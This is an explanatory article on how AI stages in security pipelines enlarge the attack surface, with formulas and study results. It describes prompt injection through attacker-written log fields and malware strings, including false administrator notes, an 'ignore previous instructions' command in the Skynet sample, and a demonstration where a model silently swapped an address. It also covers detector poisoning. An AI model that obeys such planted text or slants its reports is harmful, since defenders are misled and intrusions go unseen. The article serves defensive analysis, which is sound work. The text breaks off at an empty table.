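# When adding AI to a defensive pipeline enlarges the attack surface

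## Defensive pipelines and their attack surface

A defensive pipeline is the series of steps an organisation takes to collect evidence of abuse, interpret it and act on it. Banks run such pipelines on card payments, social networks on posts, and AI companies on the behaviour of their own models. In computer security, the pipeline usually belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks.

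Organisations increasingly use AI in these steps because analysts cannot read everything that arrives, and hand-written rules often miss new kinds of attack. Much of the data a defensive pipeline processes comes from attackers, such as malicious web requests and fraudulent payment forms. A trained model that processes this data may catch attacks that were previously missed, but it may also give attackers a new target.

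A stage in a pipeline can be a fixed rule, learned or human-held. A fixed rule is written in advance and always produces the same result from the same input. A learned stage gets its behaviour from a trained model. At a human-held stage, the pipeline waits for a person to decide. A stage's authority is what it may do by itself, such as adding an alert, closing one, recommending an action or changing a system.

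### One malicious request, from arrival to review

Suppose an attacker sends an online shop a web request containing a SQL injection, text that the shop's database will run as a command if the site handles it carelessly.

The web server first records the request in a log. A fixed rule normally does this, copying certain fields into a set format. A learned stage might pick out which records to store, and a person decides which systems to log, but nobody reads the requests as they come in. The attacker chose much of what is logged: the web address, the body of the request, any username tried, and the "user agent", the line in which a browser identifies itself. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a study of language models as SOC assistants, point out that defenders log such requests by design, so an attacker can get text into the record just by sending a request.

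CRS, a published rule set for web application firewalls (filters that stand in front of a website), is an example of detection by fixed rules. According to CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, more than 50 of its rules cover SQL injection. Each match with a critical-severity rule adds 5 points to a request's score by default, and the firewall refuses the request once the score reaches a threshold, which CRS advises setting at 5. A real SQL injection can easily score 15 or 20 points, but a rarer attack that only one rule covers scores 5, so an operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms lets the rarer attack in.

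A learned detector produces an estimate instead of a count of matches. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, runs a model that gives every request a "bot score". The score estimates whether a program or a human sent the request, based on about 60 of its traits. Cloudflare's customers write rules about which scores to block, so a fixed rule acts on a learned number. A trained analyst would recognise many SQL injections at a glance, but not as fast as a busy site receives requests.

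If the firewall raises an alert, the next step is triage, which sorts alerts by whether and how urgently they need attention. A fixed rule can rank alerts by score or merge those from one sender. An analyst reads the log entry, checks what else the sender did and judges the alert. To use a language model for triage, software puts a batch of log entries in the model's prompt and asks it to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. The prompt then includes text written by the attacker, and the model responds to what that text means.

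Responding to an attack might involve blocking an address, resetting a password or taking a server offline. A fixed rule does the same thing every time its condition holds. A person can weigh the harm of an hour's downtime against the harm of leaving an intruder inside. An AI agent with the right tools can choose a command and run it. *LogJack* (2026) describes agents for cloud operations that read logs and often have the access to run infrastructure commands.

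Finally, somebody reviews what happened and adjusts the pipeline. A fixed rule changes only when an engineer edits it, and analysts may remember the case. A learned stage may retrain on recent data. Cloudflare, for example, says it constantly updates models that learn from the traffic on its network. When a detector retrains this way, the requests it receives, including an attacker's, help shape later versions.

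### Measuring an attack surface

An attack surface is, loosely, all the points at which an adversary can put something into a system or make it do something. Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a system by counting these points instead of bugs in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. Manadhata and Wing then developed the idea into a formal measure, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied it to mail and file-transfer servers in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*.

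Their definition has three parts. Entry and exit points are the pieces of code through which data comes in or goes out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are lasting things like files, through which an attacker can pass data to the system indirectly. A plain count of these would mislead, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. So each one receives a weight:

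contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

The damage potential of a piece of code depends on the privileges it runs with, since an attacker who takes it over gains them. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type, because a file can hold a program, unlike some other kinds of record. Effort depends on the access rights that an attacker must first obtain. The measure of the whole system is three sums, one each for code, channels and data items.

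To illustrate the weights, suppose a script reads a log that anyone on the internet can get text into, so effort is 1. If the script can only read, its privileges are worth 1 and its contribution is 1. If it can also change firewall settings, its privileges are worth 5 and its contribution rises to 5, even though nobody has added an entry point.

Manadhata and colleagues interpret a large attack surface as meaning that an attacker can probably exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and more damage. It does not mean that the system has many flaws. A smaller surface is also not always better. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that uninstalling security software shrinks the attack surface without necessarily making anyone safer. Removing an AI stage may likewise shrink the surface without improving security.

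### What an AI stage can add

An AI stage can give an attacker a new channel to write to. In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, code that writes to a log is an exit point. Once a language model reads that log, the code that passes the log to the model becomes an entry point, and the attacker's text can influence what the pipeline does next.

Software engineers can prevent a similar problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send commands and data to the database separately so that it never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A job applicant can therefore hide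 a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Various techniques make such attacks harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule them out. The shop's attacker can thus target both the database and the model in one request, and only the database has a complete defence.

An AI stage can also add a decision that an adversary can flip. CRS only adds points, so nothing an attacker writes in a request can lower its score, and the attacker's best option is to avoid matching the rules. A model that weighs evidence can also count evidence of innocence, including evidence the attacker made up. Pandey and Bhujang list what an attacker would want from a triage model: a harmless label on a malicious event, a summary that leaves out the attack, or advice to do nothing. The model needs no tools to produce any of these, and each can delay containment of the intrusion. The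 formal measure captures this risk poorly because it estimates the damage code can do from the code's privileges, and a triage model with almost no privileges can still lead a SOC to ignore a break-in.

Finally, AI can add authority that an adversary can exploit. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a "confused deputy" when it acts on behalf of someone with low privileges. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that, when a model can call tools, designers should assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. The authority a stage holds therefore limits the damage a successful deception can do.

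Not every AI stage brings all of these. Cloudflare's bot score is a decision that a sender may be able to flip. But a sentence addressed to the model would have no effect, because the model works from a list of traits. The score has only the authority that a customer's rules give it.

### Would the attack have existed without the stage?

An AI stage has enlarged the attack surface if an attack on the pipeline stops working when the stage is replaced with whatever did the job before (a rule, a person or nothing). If the attack still works, the pipeline was already exposed to it.

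The SQL injection would be possible without the AI, because it targets the database. Attackers could also disguise requests to get past rules, so what matters there is whether the learned stage makes disguise easier or harder. A false note in the user agent saying that an administrator has approved the request would have no effect on a rule that looks for SQL commands, so if the model replaced such a rule, adding the model created the attack.

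If the model replaced an analyst, it is less clear whether the attack surface grew. A tired analyst might believe the note, but an analyst can also call the administrator to check. Different analysts will not all fall for the same wording, whereas an attacker can reuse wording that works on one copy of a model wherever that model runs.

A stage that fails the test may still be worth using. A detector can make two new attacks possible while stopping a thousand old ones, and judging whether that tradeoff is worthwhile requires knowing the error rates and costs.

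### Ways in which a stage goes wrong

The terms below describe deliberate attacks, ordinary errors and breakdowns. The examples all come from the shop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changing an input so that a detector misses it | The attacker rewords the SQL injection until it looks like a product search |
| Poisoning | Corrupting the data from which a detector learns | The attacker sends odd but harmless requests for weeks, until the retrained detector accepts odd requests |
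| Prompt injection | Placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows it or gives it weight | The user agent contains a note calling the request an approved test |
| False positive | A harmless event that a stage marks as an attack | The firewall refuses a customer called O'Brien because of the apostrophe |
| False negative | An attack that a stage marks as harmless | Triage closes the alert about the real SQL injection |
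| Fail-open | Letting everything through when a check breaks down | The detector crashes and the shop serves every request unchecked |
| Fail-closed | Blocking everything when a check breaks down | The detector crashes and no customer can reach the shop |

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call prompt injection "indirect" when it arrives through a resource the model consumes rather than from the user. The planted user agent is an example, because the malicious text comes from the log and not from the analyst using the model.

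An attacker who can crash a security check can get past it if it fails open, or shut down the site if it fails closed. Checks can also break without an attacker. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of the file that lists the traits for Cloudflare's bot model, pushing it past the software's limit of 200 traits. Cloudflare's newer proxy system returned error pages, in effect failing closed. The older system stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. Cloudflare took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again.

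Without the bot model, there would have been no such file and no such outage. But a second global outage, on 5 December, began with a control flag in Cloudflare's configuration system rather than the model. Cloudflare has since adopted a third option, "fail stale": the software rejects an unreadable update and keeps the last good version. If there is no good version, the bot check now fails open.

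### Attacks on training and attacks on use

Well before language models, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* whether adding machine learning to a system introduces vulnerability. Their main example is an intrusion detector that labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They divide attacks on the detector by when they happen. "Causative" attacks influence the training data to change what the detector learns, while "exploratory" attacks probe the trained detector for intrusions it already misses.

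Either sort of attack can have one of two aims. An attack on integrity gets an intrusion past the detector. An attack on availability causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless. If an administrator switches it off in response, as Barreno and colleagues note may happen, the attacker no longer needs to disguise an intrusion.

Attackers can target fixed rules in use in much the same way as they target a model in use. Anyone can install CRS and try requests on a private copy until one passes, just as Barreno and colleagues warn that an adversary can do with a publicly available classifier. Attacks on training don't apply to a fixed rule, because it has no training data. An attacker might still mislead an engineer who adjusts thresholds after looking at past alerts, but then a person has to make the change.

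Barreno and colleagues analyze how hard it is to mislead a detector that retrains, using a deliberately simple example. The detector averages past normal events, draws a sphere of fixed radius R around that average, and flags anything outside. It retrains only on events it has classed as normal. To get an intrusion that lies outside the sphere past the detector, the attacker places a harmless event at the sphere's edge, on the side nearest the intrusion. The detector accepts the event and retrains on it, which moves the average slightly toward the intrusion, and the attacker then repeats the step.

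If the average starts out resting on N events, the first planted event moves it by R/(N+1), the second by R/(N+2), and so on in shrinking steps. Adding up the steps gives the least number of planted events, M, that will move the sphere by D times its own radius:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 events at the start, moving the sphere by one radius takes about 1,700 planted events, by two radii about 6,400, and by three about 19,100. This exponential growth favours the defender, as does a tightly drawn sphere. Still, an attacker can easily send 1,700 web requests, and the precaution about retraining does not help, because the detector considers every planted event normal. These figures assume that the attacker knows the detector completely and supplies all of its new data. Honest traffic mixed in with the planted events would slow the drift.

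An attacker can do harm with access to a small share of the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make a widely known type of learned spam filter useless.

The NIST taxonomy still separates training-stage attacks from deployment-stage attacks. Prompt injection through a log is a deployment-stage attack, but the old comparison with rule-based detection fits it poorly, because the attacker can not only look for something the detector misses but also write log text to influence its verdict.

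Barreno and colleagues also identified a trade-off that holds for any choice of model. A detector that learns more from its data adapts better, but an adversary can also influence more of what it learns. The more its designers fix in advance, the less it can adapt. In the extreme case of a fixed rule, nobody can poison the detector through its training data, but it will keep missing a new attack until someone rewrites the rule.

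## The arithmetic of adding an AI stage

An AI stage can help an organisation catch more attacks on an ordinary day, but an attacker who manipulates it can make the organisation miss attacks it would otherwise have caught. Simple arithmetic shows which effect is larger, and the result depends mainly on how much authority the stage has. Numbers in the worked examples are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

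Take a SOC with no AI. Its detector raises an alert for a share d of attacks. Analysts have time to read a share r of the alerts, and when an alert concerns a real attack they recognise it with probability h. The SOC therefore catches this share of attacks:

D = d × r × h

With d = 0.9, r = 0.5 and h = 0.9, the SOC catches 40.5% of attacks. The detector and the analysts each correctly identify nine in ten of the attacks they examine, so most of the loss comes from alerts that nobody reads.

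### A stage that can only add alerts

Suppose the SOC adds a model that can raise alerts but cannot close any. If the model flags a share a of the attacks that the detector misses, the SOC catches:

D = [d + (1 − d)a] × r × h

An attacker who fools the model completely reduces a to zero, which restores the old formula. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the same property in intrusion detectors that run side by side, where an alarm from any one of them counts. Adding a detector can widen the group's coverage but not narrow it, though it increases running costs and false alarms.

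False alarms matter because they lower r. Suppose a = 0.5, so that 95% of attacks now raise an alert. If analysts still read half of all alerts, the SOC catches 42.8%. But if they had time to read only 500 of 1,000 alerts before, they can still read only 500 now. About 55 additional alerts from the model cancel the gain. If the model adds 250, r falls to 0.4 and the SOC catches 34% of attacks, less than it caught without the model, even though nobody has fooled the model.

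An attacker can also create false alarms on purpose. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) simulated an adversary who sends extra alerts to a team of inspectors. When the adversary's budget matched the defender's and had a daily cap, the backlog stayed in the "green" band in all 500 runs. With a budget 10% larger, the adversary pushed the backlog into the "red" band for 22% of the hours.

A SOC can protect itself by setting aside separate time for the model's alerts. The old alerts then get as much attention as before, so the detection rate cannot fall below its old level.

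### A stage that can close alerts

A SOC that is short of reading time has more to gain from a model that shortens the list. Such a model closes the alerts it classes as harmless, and some of those will be real attacks. The suppression rate, s, is the share of real attacks it closes. The SOC now catches an attack only if the detector flags it, the model leaves the alert open, an analyst reads the alert and the analyst recognises the attack:

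D = d(1 − s)rh

If the model closes enough false alarms that analysts can read everything that remains, then r = 1 and, with the same d and h as before, D = 0.81(1 − s).

| Pipeline | s | r | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 0.5 | 40.5% |
| AI making ordinary errors | 0.05 | 1 | 77% |
| AI under manipulation, with a simple defence | 0.15 | 1 | 69% |
| AI under manipulation, with no defence | 0.68 | 1 | 26% |

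The 5% is an assumption, while 15% and 68% are rates that Pandey and Bhujang measured for one model.

The AI stage breaks even when D is the same with and without it. Since d and h appear on both sides, they cancel, which leaves:

s = 1 − (r before ÷ r after) = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5

The stage therefore helps as long as it suppresses less than half of the real attacks. A SOC can tolerate more error if its analysts were missing more alerts. The break-even suppression rate rises to 0.9 if analysts read only 10% of alerts and falls to 0.1 if they already read 90%, in which case even the defended model would do harm under manipulation.

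The cancellation also assumes that analysts stay equally careful. If they relax because a model has already sorted the alerts, and h drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the break-even falls from 0.5 to about 0.44.

The no-AI figure of 40.5% may be too generous, however, because it assumes that the unread half of the alerts is random. Many teams read alerts in order of priority, and an attacker who knows the order can choose attacks that raise low-priority alerts. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game between a defender with limited reading time and an attacker who knows the defender's policy. In tests on recorded network traffic with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, following Suricata's built-in priorities did worst. Spreading the reading evenly over alert types did better, and a learned policy that partly randomised its choices did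 50% better still.

Against such an attacker, r without AI could be close to zero. A model that lets analysts read every remaining alert removes that hiding place but creates another, so a fair comparison has to let the attacker adapt to both the old pipeline and the new one.

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of closing authority in a three-level malware detector. The first level compares each program with known malware signatures. At the second, a model examines the file without running it. At the third, an emulator runs the program and another model judges its behaviour. In the standard version, the file model can label a program as malware but cannot clear one, so every harmless program that the signatures don't recognise goes through the emulator, and a verdict takes four seconds or more on average.

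Letting the file model clear programs made most versions about ten times faster. The version that was quickest to train still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false positives. But it cleared programs so freely that disguised malware could beat the whole pipeline by getting past the file model alone. Its behaviour model had also trained on only 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and stopped almost none of the disguised malware that reached it. The slow standard version was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker. A more cautious threshold removed much of this difference, leaving detection under attack on average less than 10% below the standard version's.

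### How many attackers must manipulate the stage

Not every attacker will know about the model or bother to address it. If a share m of attackers use the manipulation, and s is 0.68 for them and 0.05 for everyone else, the average suppression rate is:

s = 0.05 + 0.63m

Without a defence, s reaches the break-even of 0.5 when m is about 0.71, so the model does net harm only if more than about 71% of attackers manipulate it. With the simple defence, s never exceeds 0.15, so the stage still helps even if every attacker tries to manipulate the model.

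That threshold gives all attacks equal weight. If attackers who manipulate the model do five times as much damage per attack as others, the SOC should weight their attacks by five, which lowers the threshold from 71% to 33%.

The value of m is also likely to rise. An attacker facing the undefended model cuts the chance of getting caught from 77% to 26% by adding a line of text. Once working text circulates, attackers have little reason not to use it, so an organisation that relies on a low m is assuming that attackers won't find out about it.

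### A stage that can act

A triage model that closes alerts can, at worst, hide attacks that were already possible. An agent that can reset passwords or shut down servers can also do the damage itself. For example, a planted log entry might persuade the shop's agent to take its own payment server offline. Nobody could have caused that loss in this way before the agent existed, so it needs its own term:

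yearly net value = savings − (attempts × success rate × loss per success)

Suppose an agent saves a firm $2m a year through reduced staff time and faster response. Attackers try to manipulate it five times a year and succeed 10% of the time, and each success causes a $5m loss. The expected loss is 5 × 0.1 × $5m = $2.5m a year, so the agent costs the firm $0.5m a year overall.

Now suppose a person must approve each action. The savings fall to $1.5m, because approval takes time, and the success rate falls to 2%.

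| | Acts alone | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | $2.0m | $1.5m |
| Expected loss from manipulation | $2.5m | $0.5m |
| Net value | −$0.5m | +$1.0m |
| Success rate at which the agent breaks even | 8% | 6% |
| Chance of at least one loss in a year | 41% | 10% |

The approval step reduces savings by $0.5m and expected losses by $2.0m, assuming that approvers stop four out of five manipulated actions. If they stop only one in five, the success rate is 8% and the net value is −$0.5m, the same as without the approval step.

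The expected loss also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. With approval, the firm loses nothing in most years, but it loses at least $5m in about one year in ten. A firm that could not survive such a loss should give more weight to the last row of the table than to the expected loss.

Attempts may also increase once attackers learn that an agent is worth attacking. The firm has more control over the loss per success, because that depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent can only block single addresses for an hour, a success might cost $50,000 instead of $5m. Five attempts a year at a 10% success rate would then cost $25,000 a year on average, and the firm may not need an approval step.

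### When stages fail together

The formula d(1 − s)rh is correct only if each rate describes the attacks that reach that stage. A SOC that tests every stage separately and multiplies the results assumes that the stages fail independently. That assumption is doubtful when the stages read the same attacker-written text. If an analyst reads the model's summary instead of the log, text that misleads the model can also mislead the analyst, lowering h as it raises s.

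Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula for two detectors, A and B, that miss shares Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> of attacks on average:

P(both miss) = Q<sub>A</sub> × Q<sub>B</sub> + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose half of all attacks are plain and half are disguised, and each detector misses 2% of the plain ones and 38% of the disguised ones. Each detector then misses 20% of attacks overall. If their misses were independent across all attacks, 4% of attacks would get past both. If their misses are independent only within each kind of attack, 7.2% get past both. This rises to 14.4% if every attacker switches to disguise.

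If B instead had the opposite weakness, missing 38% of plain attacks and 2% of disguised ones, its average would be unchanged, but the pair would miss only 0.8% of attacks of either kind. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of by an overall average, and choosing pairs that cover each other's weaknesses. In the shop, a check on how many records the database returns would complement a model that reads the request, because a reassuring note in the request does not change the number of records returned.

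A second language model is a less reliable complement. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept the same false claim in terms of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two stages have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when their errors overlap completely. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, reading their judgments from both their answers and their internal activity. One method of reading internal activity gave an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families. If the two stages' errors had that correlation, both would be wrong about 2.2% of the time, over four times the rate for independent errors.

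Adding more models runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation φ:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of φ = 0.391 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. Across three sets of questions, majority votes were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been, and the best single model roughly matched or beat the panel.

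Studies disagree on whether buying the second model from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about the same correlation within and across providers. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both models were wrong, because the models' individual error rates mattered too. Better models may not solve this either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

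None of these four comparisons involved an attacker trying to fool both models at once. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of attack on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The attacker planted five false documents for each of 100 questions. The defence screened documents on arrival, ranked the retrieved ones by trust, then had three models from different vendors vote on the answer. It cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

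The attacker then changed only the formatting of the false documents. All 500 got past the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the reformatted documents faced no defence. The other two layers failed together because both relied on the same retrieved text. The false documents supported one another, so they ranked as more trustworthy than the true one. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the lowest-ranked document, which was often the true one. When every retrieved document was false, the models agreed most strongly and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

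The defence does net harm only when more than 93% of attackers reformat their documents. But an attacker facing no defence has no reason to reformat, since the original documents work better there. If attackers always choose the version that works best, the defence lowers their success rate from 79% to 62%, a far smaller improvement than the drop to 1% in the first test. On a second set of questions, the drop is from 89% to 85%.

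### Accuracy on ordinary data and against an opponent

A detector's accuracy on past data is an average over the attacks in that data. Attackers who adapt will send the attacks it misses, so the average can stay high while the detector becomes easy to evade.

In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for four types of model trained to recognise phishing websites from 30 traits. On ordinary test data, the models scored between 0.979 and 0.995 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random phishing site as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. The researchers then calculated the lowest-cost set of changes that would get each detected site past the model. A change that the site's operator could make within a day had a cost of one unit, and changes to traits such as the age of the domain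 had higher costs.

For all four models, the median cost of disguising a detected site was 2 units. More than 80% of the changes involved the same few low-cost traits, so a model with a better AUC offered little extra protection. Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a share α of detected sites can get through with one change at the lowest available cost, then at least that share can be disguised for no more than that cost. In their main test, 31% of detected sites could get through this way.

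The limit applies to any classifier, including a hand-written rule that uses the same traits, so replacing the model with a rule may not make evasion harder. The defender needs traits that are hard to fake, or a classifier that an attacker cannot flip with one easy change.

Defences for language models show a similar gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of these attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

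Game theory helps explain why past accuracy is a poor guide. In the model of Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, an attacker chooses the attack with the highest payoff:

payoff = reward − (chance of detection × cost of detection)

Suppose attack X is worth 10 to the attacker, attack Y is worth 6, and being detected reduces the payoff of either by 8. Without a detector, every attacker uses X, so the defender trains a detector that catches 90% of X and 20% of Y. It catches 90% of past attacks, which were all X. But the expected payoff is now 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 for X and 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4 for Y, so attackers switch to Y and the detector catches only 20% of attacks.

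Dritsoula and colleagues analyse what happens when attacker and defender both keep adapting. Attackers imitate normal behaviour, choosing among the patterns that benefit them most. The defender does best by switching at random between several thresholds, because attackers facing a fixed threshold would know exactly how far they could safely go. Switching at random means giving up the predictability of a fixed rule.

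In the example, the detector is still useful at 20%, because attackers have settled for an attack worth 6 instead of 10. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* reaches a related conclusion: an intrusion detector's positive value comes from deterring attackers, and better detection helps by deterring more of them. The detector has positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on what attackers stand to gain and lose. Below that level, it encourages attacks and leaves the firm worse off than having no detector. The firm can avoid this by setting the detector's detection and false-alarm rates to suit its attackers.

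## AI that reads logs and files to sort alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a triage model's suppression rate matters even if nobody tries to manipulate the model. Attackers can also raise that rate, because they write much of what the model reads.

### Evidence written by the attacker

An attacker who plants instructions for an AI system in a web page or an email usually can't be sure that the system will retrieve them. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls planted text that is never retrieved "a dud". EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, repeated its instructions under many headings in one long email, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve them.

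In a SOC, delivery takes no extra effort, because the pipeline logs the attacker's requests and login attempts anyway.

A SOC that deletes suspicious text may be deleting evidence of the attack, whereas a recruiter's software can strip hidden sentences from a CV without losing anything it needs.

Attackers can plant text in malicious programs too. A program file contains readable "strings", such as error messages, file names and web addresses, which analysts use to work out what the program does without running it. Most programs are too big to fit in a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that triage software therefore gives the model an extract, typically the strings, some details about the file and a list of the system functions it uses. A malware author can change what the model reads, without changing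 what the program does, by adding strings that the program never uses.

### Manipulating verdicts on logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well planted text works in logs. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, three jobs that a SOC might assign: labelling log entries, summarising them and recommending a response. They then tried four kinds of planted text:

- direct commands to disregard earlier instructions
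- false claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from a SOC administrator
- imitations of the log's structure, which make the log appear to end with a verdict already given
- commands made to look like encoded data

They tested each kind of planted text against four set-ups. One had no defence. Another put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a filter for suspicious keywords or a restriction on the answers the model could give. Testing all four kinds of text in every set-up, on three jobs, gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious, and every malicious log had planted text in one field.

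Direct commands did not get the model to mark any of the 120 malicious logs as harmless in any set-up, and commands disguised as encoded data also failed every time. False claims of authority led the model to mark 68% of malicious logs as harmless when there was no defence. The failed attacks serve as a rough control because they show that the model could recognise this sort of log as a threat even with odd text in it.

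The table gives the success rates for the two kinds of text that worked well.

| Job and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
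| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The main rates have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so 15% and 22% may not differ. But restricting the answers seems to have made false authority more effective against labels, raising its success rate from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang note that this defence acts only on the output, after the model has processed the false claim. They suggest that having fewer possible answers leads the model to choose "harmless" more often, though they did not test that explanation separately.

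If an attacker picks the most effective text for each job, the average success rate is about 68% with no defence, 43% with tags, 30% with restricted answers and 26% with the filter. Restricted answers look like the best defence when the average covers all the attacks and jobs, where they cut the success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but half of those attacks hardly ever work and an attacker has no reason to use them. The best defence also depends on the job. For labels, tags alone did at least as well as anything more elaborate.

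These rates apply to single log entries, and an intrusion often leaves several. Suppose an attacker sends three requests to an undefended model, each with a 68% chance of being labeled harmless. If the chances were independent, all three would get through 31% of the time. But copies of the same text sent to the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably between 31% and 68%. With tags, where the success rate is 17%, the range would be 0.5% to 17%.

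The experiment has several limits. Pandey and Bhujang generated the logs from templates, whereas real logging software often cuts off or alters fields, which might help or hinder an attacker. They tested only one model, which is small and now old. The model handled each log separately, so the results don't show whether text in one entry can change the verdict on another. The attackers could not revise their text after seeing it fail. Pandey and Bhujang do not report how often the model flagged the 80 harmless logs under each defence, so some of the improvement may have come with more false alarms.

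Pandey and Bhujang's results show how quickly knowledge of these attacks goes out of date. They built a simulated analyst that followed the findings of earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would suppress 92% of malicious logs when no defence was in place, but they suppressed none. A SOC that tested its triage model only with the best-known commands would have concluded that the model was safe.

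### Why summaries are more exposed than labels

Planted text can affect a summary in more ways than a label, which can take only a few values. It can influence which events the model includes, what it leaves out and how certain the summary sounds.

In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, text that imitated the log's structure spoiled 96% of undefended summaries but only 17% of labels. The spoiled summaries mostly left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. In one case, the model described a log entry containing an unmistakable SQL injection as routine traffic. Hardly any of the spoiled summaries called the event harmless outright, so software that checks the output for false "harmless" labels would miss nearly all of these failures.

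The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because a summary counted as spoiled if it merely played down the attack, while a label counted only if it was changed to "harmless". But the model downgraded labels less severely, such as from "malicious" to "suspicious", in fewer than 8% of cases, so counting those too would not close the gap.

Planted text can also change the facts in a summary. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes demonstrations by its SpiderLabs research team, in which a chatbot summarised logs for security analysts. The researchers put an instruction in the user agent of a web request, telling the model to replace the sender's network address with another and not to mention the change, and the model did so. The attack also worked with the instruction in the web address and, on a different model, in the username of a failed login over SSH, a common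 service for controlling computers remotely.

An analyst who trusted such a summary might block an innocent customer and leave the attacker connected. Software can prevent this error by copying the address straight from the log into the report, so the model never rewrites it.

LevelBlue shows one response for each example and does not name the models, so its demonstrations give no success rate. But they used direct instructions, which changed no labels in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. A model that resists such instructions when labelling may still follow them when summarising. Pandey and Bhujang found weaker evidence of this difference, as direct instructions spoiled up to 15% of summaries.

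Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support any judgment that an event is harmless. This would make a false claim of authority easier to catch. If the only support for "an administrator approved this" is the suspicious request's user agent field, an analyst can see that the claim came from the sender.

### Commands and cover stories in malware

In June 2025, an anonymous user uploaded a malware sample named Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The sample contained text telling any AI model that read it to drop its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. When Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, neither followed the command and both continued the analysis (*In the Wild*, 2025). The program seemed half-finished, so it may have been an experiment rather than a serious attack.

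Choi and colleagues took 50 malicious Windows programs and added false information presenting each one as part of a legitimate security product. The added material never ran, and the model could still see each program's suspicious features. The material offered an innocent explanation for those features and contained no command.

Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 35 of the 50 programs malicious. It rated 30 of those 35 harmless with the cover story added, but none when the researchers used direct commands instead. They then gave the same 35 altered programs to two other models.

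| Model | Harmless | Suspicious or undecided | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
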